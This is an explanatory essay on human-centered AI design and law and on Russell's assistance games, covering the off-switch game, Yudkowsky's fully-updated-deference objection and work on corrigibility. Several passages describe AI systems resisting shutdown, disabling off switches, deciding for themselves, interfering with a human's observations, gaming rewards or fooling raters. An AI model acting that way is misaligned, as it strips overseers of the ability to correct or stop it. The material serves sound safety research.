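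Shneiderman also warns of two dangers, excessive automation and excessive human control. An example of excessive automation is Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The designers believed this system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could prevent, and Shneiderman approves of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers and controls that stop train drivers from speeding.

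The two axes are less independent than the diagram suggests. In The Next Web (2022), Shneiderman explained that designers can automate some tasks heavily and leave creative and personal choices to the user. Cameras work this way. But for any single decision, such as whether to fire an airbag, giving the sensor more control leaves the driver with less. The framework's insight is that a product contains many decisions, which designers can divide between the user and the computer. Neither axis has a unit of measurement, so two designers could put the same chatbot in different corners of the diagram and have no way to settle the disagreement.

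Besides the diagram, Shneiderman proposed that engineers keep audit trails, as aviation does with flight recorders, that managers review near misses, and that outside bodies such as insurers, auditors and regulators check the results. These measures matter because a company can give users excellent controls and still hide its failures.

### From a principle to a product

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook, Wei Xu (2026) tries to turn such principles into working steps. His process combines the existing method of human-centered design, in which a team studies users, builds prototypes, tests them and revises, with the usual life cycle of an AI system, from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished product. The example of a homework chatbot shows what each of the six stages would involve.

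1. **Problem and requirements.** The team finds out what students need and writes down the values the product should respect.
2. **Data.** It collects varied data, checks them for unfairness and involves users in the work.
3. **Building.** It chooses and trains the model while designing how students will interact with it, so that the interface is not an afterthought.
4. **Testing.** Students try the chatbot, and reviewers audit it for ethical problems.
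5. **Release.** The company tells users clearly what they are getting and gives them support.
6. **Monitoring.** The team follows complaints and ethical problems and updates the system, which may send it back to an earlier stage.

The first stage is the hardest, because an engineer cannot build directly from an instruction like "respect the student's abilities". Xu proposes a hierarchy with four levels. A broad goal leads to guiding principles, each principle to several design guidelines, and each guideline to product requirements that somebody can check. For the chatbot, the goal might be to strengthen people's abilities, and a guideline might be to give hints before answers. A requirement might be that students who have used the chatbot for a term write unaided essays at least as well as similar students who have not.

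Xu also broadens the idea of a human in the loop. Usually, a person "in the loop" takes part in critical decisions, while a person "on the loop" supervises an autonomous system and intervenes when necessary. Xu wants people involved from the first requirements to the last update, and adds loops for organisations, networks of connected AI systems and society. The success of a hospital's image-recognition software, for example, depends on its accuracy, privacy law, the hospital's routines and whether doctors trust it.

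Xu acknowledges that this rarely happens. Specialists in human-centered work often join a project after others have fixed the requirements and made the most important choices. Xu also acknowledges that principles conflict, as privacy does with personalisation, but the process does little to resolve such conflicts. Under value alignment, the table of activities lists "define human value" at the start and "validate human value" during testing, without specifying whose values these are or what would count as validating them. The process is useful because it makes it harder for a team to forget a question, but Xu does not compare products made this way with products made in other ways, so it remains unclear whether users end up better off.

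### What researchers put under the name

The difficulty arises partly because researchers have applied the name to very different work. Schmager and colleagues read 109 papers on human-centered AI and found that about two in three never defined it. Shneiderman's definition was the most popular among the rest.

In *What is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?* (2023), Tara Capel and Margot Brereton mapped the field instead of starting from a definition. They collected peer-reviewed work that explicitly used "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variant. According to Xu, they analysed more than 250 studies. They found established clusters of research on explaining AI's decisions, on designing and evaluating AI with human-centered methods, and on people and AI working as a team. Ethical AI and interaction with AI were newer areas. They also arranged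 the work along two axes, one from research led by human values to research led by technology, and the other from systems in design to systems in use.

Their own definition describes AI that uses data to empower its users while revealing its values, biases, limitations and the ethics of its data collection, so that people can challenge it. The ability to challenge it matters most, because users can have fine control over a system and still have no means of disputing its inferences about them. The method of searching for the label misses researchers who do the same work under another name and includes some who use the label only because they like it.

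*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow et al., 2023) sets out what 26 experts from North America, Europe and Asia agreed the field should do next. The experts answered questionnaires in 2021, sorted their answers into themes and ranked them online. They presented the results at a conference that July and cut them down to six challenges in a closed meeting the next day. Human well-being came first, as the overall purpose. The others were responsible design, privacy, human-centered design and evaluation, governance with independent oversight, and interaction that respects how people think.

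This is good evidence of what people in the field agree on, but weak evidence that they are right. The participants were volunteers whom the organisers found through professional networks. They included Xu and Shneiderman, who started the project according to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper* (2023). The group called itself a collaboration across academia, industry and government, but listed no government department among its affiliations. Still, the challenges are broader than Shneiderman's two axes. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to optimise a narrow outcome may sacrifice values its designers left out, and a user with excellent controls may never notice.

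Researchers who agree on these headings still disagree about whether AI should behave like a person. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, drew up 26 attributes of human-centeredness, checked them with practitioners and gave emotional intelligence a high priority alongside ethics and usability. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or partners and would rather have designers build powerful tools and reliable appliances. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator if people lead and keep the final say. The dispute hardly matters for a spreadsheet, but it affects the design of a chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to. Two designers could both call their work human-centered while one made the chatbot warmer and the other made it sound less like a friend.

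### Human-centric AI in European law

The legal meaning starts from people's status rather than their experience as users. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In a passage quoted by Schmager and colleagues, the group wrote that humans enjoy a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life, and that AI should serve humanity and the common good. The group turned these ideas into seven requirements: human agency and oversight, which came first, then robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

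The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU AI Act of 2024 gave some of them legal force. Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. This statement of purpose helps courts interpret the Act, but it doesn't require companies to do anything specific.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, school admissions or policing, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to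 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. The oversight duty in Article 14 was due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and admissions, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

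The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have a wider reach but less legal force. More than forty governments have accepted them since 2019. Under them, everyone who develops or operates AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and human-centred values, and provide safeguards that include human oversight. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm. People wronged by an AI system cannot sue under these principles, but governments can write them into laws that allow such suits.

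Britain has now asked for an international agreement with a stronger emphasis on control. In a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. During its 2027 G20 presidency, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

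"Human control" means control by a different person or group in each of these proposals. In Shneiderman's framework, it is usually the person using the device. Under Article 14, it is a trained overseer, who may be making decisions about someone else. Burnham meant humanity, or at least its governments. A jobseeker could live in a country with all the oversight rules in order and still have no control over the system that rejects her.

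*Human-centricity in AI governance* argues that policy-makers borrowed the idea from human-centered design without adapting it to government. The criticism has some merit, because a design team can choose its users and try to please them, but a government also has to protect people who never chose the product and whose interests conflict with those of its users. The bans and duties in the AI Act partly address this problem by protecting such people even if designers never considered them.

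### A well-designed product that the law forbids

Suppose a company makes a classroom camera system that analyzes pupils' faces and alerts the teacher when one seems confused or bored. The designers hold workshops with teachers and pupils, test several versions and drop the alerts that teachers find distracting. The teacher can adjust the system, ignore it or switch it off. It is highly automated but also gives teachers a great deal of control, and they like it.

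A classroom camera that infers pupils' emotions would be illegal in the European Union. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators doubted the science behind such systems and pointed to the imbalance of power between schools and pupils, or employers and workers. More design workshops would not remove that imbalance, because pupils who can't leave the classroom are in a poor position to refuse the camera, even if their teacher can switch it off.

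The opposite failure is probably more common. Imagine a recruiter who uses software to rank 400 applications a day. She has training, the authority to overrule the ranking, and a button for doing so, and an inspector checking the paperwork might well be satisfied. But she has only about a minute for each applicant and almost always accepts the ranking. Shneiderman cites research showing that monitoring autonomous systems takes people extra effort because they are unsure what the systems will do, and that they often perform worse as a result. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a court might be stricter than the inspector. A designer who watched the recruiter work for an afternoon would have spotted the problem before it reached a court.

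### The homework chatbot under both meanings

The seventeen-year-old's chatbot is a fairly good design for homework. She can ask for a hint instead of a paragraph, reject a suggestion and decide how much of the essay to write herself. This control makes the chatbot more like a camera than like the writing "auto-pilot" that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives as an example of high automation with low control.

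Her evening conversations are harder to judge on Shneiderman's axes. She has plenty of control, since she starts them, chooses the subject and can stop whenever she likes, but she may still spend more of the night talking than she meant to. A team following Xu's process is more likely to notice this, but only if it includes sleep or friendships in its requirements from the start and keeps checking after release.

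If she lives in the EU, European law would give her little protection. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk just because she uses it for homework, although software that her school used to grade her essays would. The company must make sure she knows that she is talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. It may not exploit vulnerabilities due to her age in ways that distort her behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that pleaded with her not to log off might break this rule, but 50 extra minutes of pleasant conversation probably would not. The ban on emotion recognition in schools doesn't help her either, because it covers biometric data and not the words she types.

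### Does "human-centered" exclude anything?

Some critics think the term "human-centered AI" means too little to guide designers or lawmakers. One of them, Guest, argues that all AI already involves human thought. The final version of this argument appeared in *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026.

Guest prefers to ask whether a device adds to a person's skill (enhancement), leaves it unchanged (replacement) or erodes it (displacement). Digital computers displaced the human computers who did NASA's calculations, and they obscured the work of programmers. Guest considers typical chatbot use close to displacement because the user contributes little beyond the prompt and learns little from the answer.

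Guest's categories are not clearly separated. The table in the 2025 preprint lists the adult's calculator as replacement, while the text describes it as likely enhancement because the adult saves time and loses no skill. Guest does allow the categories to overlap. The NASA example is a harder case for the scheme, which classes the digital computer as harmful because of the lost skill but does not account for what everyone else gained from faster calculation.

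A straightforward reply to Guest's main argument is that a system can include people without being designed for their benefit. A sweatshop is full of people, but nobody would call it worker-centred. Guest's argument works against definitions that require only a human somewhere in the loop. It is much weaker against definitions that require people to keep their skills and be able to control the result, and Guest's own distinction between enhancement and displacement depends on a similar standard.

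Mark Ryan, the ethicist who counted the university centres, objects to the idea of "the human". He found 1,657 results for human-centered AI in Scopus, a database of academic publications, most of them since 2019. He examined 20 texts using *The Order of Things*, in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "man" as an object of scientific study is a recent invention that may one day disappear. Ryan identified five assumptions in the texts: that merging human and artificial intelligence is desirable, that people are not yet at the centre of AI, that they should be, that AI continues a steady path of human progress, and that more human control will reduce harmful bias.

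He finds the second assumption especially weak, because nobody describes their own work as "machine-centred". Engineers already build AI for human purposes, so he thinks human-centered researchers are attacking a straw man. But Schmager and colleagues describe a common practice of improving accuracy, speed and efficiency without explicitly considering human values. Human-centered researchers can fairly criticize teams that work this way, even if those teams don't call their work machine-centred.

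Ryan asks how more human involvement could cure bias that came from human data, human designers and human interpretation. It could help because the people who look for a bias need not be the people who introduced it. An outside auditor, for example, may find what an engineer missed. But Ryan does show that adding a person is not a remedy in itself, since that person may share the bias.

Ryan's deeper worry is that AI sorts people into categories and treats them accordingly, and that definitions of the "human" have often served to exclude those who did not fit. A company could keep a person in charge of every decision and still do this. But people who fight discrimination need categories too. Researchers could not have shown that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care without knowing which patients were Black. Ryan concedes that Foucault offers little guidance on what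 to do instead. He also argues that companies can endorse human-centered AI because it requires almost nothing of them, which he calls "human-washing". This criticism is stronger against human-centered AI as a design method than against the AI Act, under which a company can be fined.

### Users and citizens

*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) finds that the literature neglects the political side of human life. The article draws on the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that people show who they are by speaking and acting among equals. In her view, politics depends on people being different from one another and having to settle their common affairs together. As users, people have needs that a product can meet, but as citizens they also have a say in whether the product should exist and who should run it.

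The classroom camera illustrates the difference. A company might ask pupils which alerts felt intrusive and then remove those alerts, but it would be much less likely to let pupils vote on whether to have cameras. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) similarly criticizes the promise to "empower" users for treating power as a gift from above and assuming that people have already given up the choice to refuse. The Lucas stewards, who demanded a say in what their company made, would have recognised the problem.

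Some methods of human-centered AI do reach beyond the user. Xu wants society to take an active part in shaping AI, and Shneiderman's proposals include regulators and other independent bodies. But Xu does not say who would represent society or what would happen if people objected. The legal principle is stronger on both points, since elected representatives passed the AI Act and could repeal it. Even so, most of the Act protects people from decisions that others make without giving them a share in making them. Arendt's objection also has a practical limit, because people cannot vote on every change to a chatbot. Somebody has to decide which choices are political and which ones designers can safely make on their own.

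### What developers and users care about

Most of these arguments are about what people ought to want. In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, Bingley et al. (2022) asked people directly, putting open questions to 75 AI developers and 130 users. They sorted the answers into themes and compared these with the principles of human-centered AI.

The developers worried about ethics, privacy and security, much as the guidelines recommend. Users' good experiences had more to do with how AI affected their lives with other people, which developers gave lower priority. Users also cared whether the system worked well for them, and were more concerned about AI understanding them than about understanding AI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a post in the newsletter Digital Psychology, quotes a parent who liked Siri because parents often have their hands full, and a person who liked a customer-service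 chatbot because it saved them a phone call.

The last finding is awkward for a field that has worked so hard on explanations. Bingley and colleagues concluded that avoiding harm is not enough and developers should pay more attention to what people need in their lives. A defender of explanations could reply that people seldom ask for one until something has gone wrong, and that someone just refused a loan would answer differently from someone asking Siri for the weather.

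The study is small and compares two somewhat different things, developers' priorities and users' experiences. It also predates chatbots that seem understanding most of the time. Developers have since given users much of what they asked for in that survey. The seventeen-year-old, for example, returns to her chatbot partly because it seems to understand her. The survey covered only users, so it provides no evidence of what matters to people who never use AI systems but are ranked or rejected by them.

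## Human-compatible AI and machines that are uncertain about what people want

Shneiderman's designs and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both give a person the means to stop a machine. Both rely on the machine not resisting, which is a reasonable assumption for a camera or for software that ranks job applicants. Stuart Russell's programme, for which the Berkeley centre opened in 2016, also covers machines capable enough to bypass their off switches. He proposes building machines that pursue people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are.

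### The trouble with fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People specify an objective, and the machine chooses the actions that maximise it. This works if the objective includes everything people care about, but Russell argues that it rarely does outside board games. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, repeats the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

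Engineers have seen programs maximise a reward without doing what their designers wanted. Brian Christian, an author affiliated with Russell's centre, describes one case in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025). Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, trained a program to maximise its points in a boat-racing game. The program steered off the course into a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and went round in circles collecting them. Children do the same. An economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet soon found her forcing water on him.

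These failures did little harm because somebody could stop them and try again. A more capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent that, since it can achieve almost no objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, only an objective and some understanding of its situation.

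In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about people's preferences is their behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about, including how the rest of her life goes. The machine should learn these preferences without adopting them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. "Behaviour" is also a broad term. It covers what people say, choose and avoid, and it includes reaching for the off switch.

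### How an assistance game works

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out what reward she seems to be pursuing. The person acts alone and the program only watches. In an assistance game they act together. The game consists of:

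- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **A_H** and **A_R**, the actions open to the human and to the machine (the "robot").
- **T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)**, the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two players take these actions in state s.
- **Θ**, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows the true value.
- **R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)**, a single reward that counts for both players.
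- **P₀**, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- **γ**, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The game begins with a randomly chosen starting state and θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Together they try to maximise the expected sum of γᵗR over all steps *t*. The machine is therefore always scored on the human's actual reward, even though it cannot calculate that reward for certain.

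The machine holds a belief b(θ), which assigns a probability to each possible θ. When the human takes action *a* in state *s*, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) × P(a | s, θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every possible θ)

Suppose a homework chatbot assigns equal probability to a student wanting to understand a method and wanting only the answer. She asks why a step works. If students who want to understand ask this 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, the probability that she wants to understand rises from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Given equal starting odds, the result depends entirely on those two percentages, which make up the chatbot's model of the student.

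Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally by basing their choices only on the current state, the machine's belief and, for the human, θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in general, although it can still be very hard.

Their example of office supplies shows why a person in such a game should behave differently from a person acting alone. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, two paperclips are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so alone she would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no information about θ would then conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she values the two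 almost equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The best solutions of the game therefore include teaching, even though the reward does not explicitly include it.

### The off-switch game with numbers

Later in 2016, the same four researchers used this approach to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot is considering one action but does not know its value to the human. The robot can act at once without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

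Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring to the human because she knows something it does not, and will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's decision as a message to the robot and finds that she has no incentive to lie.

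A robot that is certain of its objective, by contrast, gains nothing by deferring to the human. If it knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by deferring. If it knows the action is worth −20, it gets 0 by switching itself off and at most 0 by deferring. In both cases, deferring leaves it worse off if there is any chance that the human will decide wrongly.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e. That is 4.6 if she is wrong one time in ten and 1.8 if she is wrong three times in ten. Above e = 3/7, or about 43 percent, the value of deferring is negative, and the robot does better to switch itself off without consulting her.

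A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people err more often when less is at stake. With β = 5, one plausible setting of that model, she would allow the good action 88 percent of the time and the bad one 2 percent of the time, so deferring would still be worth about 5.1.

This tolerance for error shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the effect by adapting an example from Russell's book. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking in this second case is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should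 book without asking if *e* is more than about 1.2 percent. In the first case, the limit is about 31 percent.

Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also should not make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has almost no information about people's preferences cannot choose anything useful to propose. In their calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

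### Does the machine stop deferring once it has learned enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, argues that this kind of deference does not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and prints his exchange with Russell. In the post's example, a machine has wrongly concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people are horrified and try to switch it off, the machine expects a better result from resisting, finding out the colour and then making the paperclips than from letting them. If it can foresee that it will eventually know enough, it has a reason to resist from the start.

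A milder version of this occurs in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot has learned enough to put the chance that an action is good at 0.99 instead of 0.6. Acting is now worth 9.7, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. The robot will consult a human only if her error rate, e, is below about 2 percent.

Russell replied that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a starting probability of zero. If its initial beliefs are broad enough, evidence will move it towards what people want, and until then it will act cautiously and ask permission. He added that "keep observing" is itself an action. People might object to it if the machine were using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so the machine should ask about that too. Even if its final estimate of their preferences were slightly wrong and people got only 99.9 percent of the possible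 benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any rule anyone can now write for learning human values would arrive at values far from people's real ones.

If the machine has learned correctly, little is lost when it stops deferring. It would overrule Alice only when she was about to make a mistake by her own standards, and if she hates being overruled, it should have learned that too. If it has learned wrongly, people can no longer switch it off when they need to. The dispute is about whether learning can go wrong in ways that more evidence will not correct. Russell's 99.9 percent doesn't settle this, because it measures the machine's error by how little harm the error does. Midas left only a few details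 out of his wish, and he starved because of them. The original paper concedes part of Yudkowsky's point by noting that if the robot can learn about the objective in other ways, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programmer's mistake can cause this kind of failure. In his scenarios, errors in the set of possible rewards programmed into the machine remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey prefers to make shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on every assumption about human values being right. He acknowledges that this is difficult to build into a machine that learns values.

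A machine can also get stuck without any programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot with a handful of toy blocks. The robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are already in place, and the next one must go at the side for A but can go at the side or on top for B. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, and therefore that someone who wants B would choose the side half the time.

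Suppose she wants A, but the robot initially has only a 25 percent belief in A. If she puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises that belief to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. That is still less than half, so the robot finishes B. It also finishes B if she puts the block on top. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, no move will get her A.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that she knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B would then put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning is enough in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. This improves on treating people as if they were alone, but earlier critics worried that it would backfire with people who are not trying to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes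 the robot more responsive to what people do. The robot could still mistake a tired person's stray remark for a signal.

Russell's colleagues have also dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out that earlier theories of shutdown assumed people know everything the AI knows, whereas a powerful AI might have vast amounts of private information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that when each side sees only part of the situation, an assistant that shares the human's goals must sometimes interfere with what she can observe in order to help her as well as possible. This holds even if she plays perfectly and the assistant has otherwise equivalent actions that leave her view alone.

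Neth doubts whether machines would always want to learn about people. The proof that machines benefit from deferring to people resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. People might prefer machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible machine would allow for its own mistakes. These points show that machines are not guaranteed always to defer. They give less reason to predict that machines will often refuse, since a small chance of an updating mistake makes a machine refuse free information only in some situations, which may be rare.

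### Inconsistent people and crowds

Assistance games treat a person as having a utility function, which gives every outcome a consistent score. The Astral Codex Ten post questions whether people have one. Its writer had rewritten the article several times, frowning, and wondered whether this revealed a preference for writing and deleting articles. People want different things on different days, and want things without wanting their consequences. The same behaviour can also have different explanations. A man who misses his train every Monday may dislike his job, or he may just be bad at getting out of the house. A machine cannot tell which from the missed trains alone, so somebody has to give it rules for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

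According to the post, this only moves the problem up a level. Russell compares it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but writing down a method that finds it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but denied that anyone has such a rule. Russell's comparison also understates the difficulty of his programme in one respect, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but there is no similar check on a claim about what a person really wants. Even a perfect check would leave open whether satisfying preferences is the same as making a life go well, which is a question for theories of well-being.

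The standard game also has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups of people with competing objectives as an interesting future extension, and the Astral Codex Ten post also sets the problem aside. When several people are involved, it is harder to interpret one person's use of the off switch. Suppose an action benefits three people by 2 each and harms a fourth by 5. The net benefit is 1, but the fourth person will try to switch the robot off. The robot can infer from her decision that the action is bad for her, but not whether it is bad overall.

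In *Human Compatible*, Russell favours something close to utilitarianism, in which a machine gives equal weight to everyone's preferences. Under this rule, the robot would go ahead. The rule requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's losses, which economists have argued about for a century. It also means that the fourth person's off switch may not work for her. A designer could give everyone a veto instead, but then almost nothing would happen. Assistance games can represent either rule but don't provide a reason to choose between them.

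### From block puzzles to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that people be perfectly rational. The largest jump came from the Berkeley group. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks.

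A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it. The assistant works in the same space, 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and has to infer the plan from what the person does. Both players gain a point for every correct change to a block and lose a point for every wrong one. When trained with PPO, a popular learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its changes early in training were wrong and lost points.

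AssistanceZero uses one neural network to predict both the plan of the house and the person's next moves. It then chooses its own actions with a separate search procedure, which tries out sequences of moves against those predictions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero program does when it plays Go and chess. Unlike AlphaZero, which is given the rules that decide who wins, AssistanceZero has to estimate what counts as success.

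Training the assistants required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed people choose nearly the best action predicted real people badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. This confirms that a wrong model of people does harm, but suggests that data from real people can undo much of it, at least for building houses.

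The final comparison used both simulated and real people:

| Assistant | Actions needed by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant | Helpfulness to real people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
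| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

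With 16 participants, the ratings are imprecise, but the gap between AssistanceZero and the imitating assistant is too large to be noise. The task is a greater limitation. The researchers gave every player a complete plan that never changed, so the game did not test whether an assistant can help people who do not know what they want. The assistant also had only one person to please.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from the Berkeley group with Russell as a co-author, studies a game that a human and an AI assistant play many times while the human's preferences change. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. The researchers compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight.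 Their learning methods are the first efficient ones with a guarantee, and ensure that over time the players earn at least about 63 percent of that best total. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

Halving the average shortfall from that 63 percent takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds, or only about four times as many if the two players agree on a code beforehand. The guarantee requires both the human and the assistant to follow their prescribed learning methods, but people don't run an optimisation algorithm to decide what to tell a chatbot. The preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant cannot influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without that restriction.

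### Assistance games and human ratings

Commercial chatbots learn mainly through other methods, including human ratings in post-training. Christian describes how people relate to machines under three of these methods. A designer who writes a reward function is like a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. With inverse reinforcement learning, the designer is more like a teacher with an apprentice. Training on ratings produces the answer a focus group would like best.

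The ratings method became prominent in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They could not write a formula for a backflip or demonstrate one with a joystick, so they showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked closer to a backflip. A few hundred answers were enough. This method follows Russell's principle that information about preferences should come from human behaviour. But training then usually treats the learned model of those ratings as a fixed objective to maximise, as in the standard model, although the objective is better informed.

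Laidlaw and colleagues see two main drawbacks to training chatbots on human ratings. An answer that only looks helpful can fool raters, so training may reward it. And because people usually rate one answer at a time, a chatbot gets little credit for a clarifying question that would help three messages later. In an assistance game, the score depends on whether the person gets what she wanted, so asking a good question can raise it.

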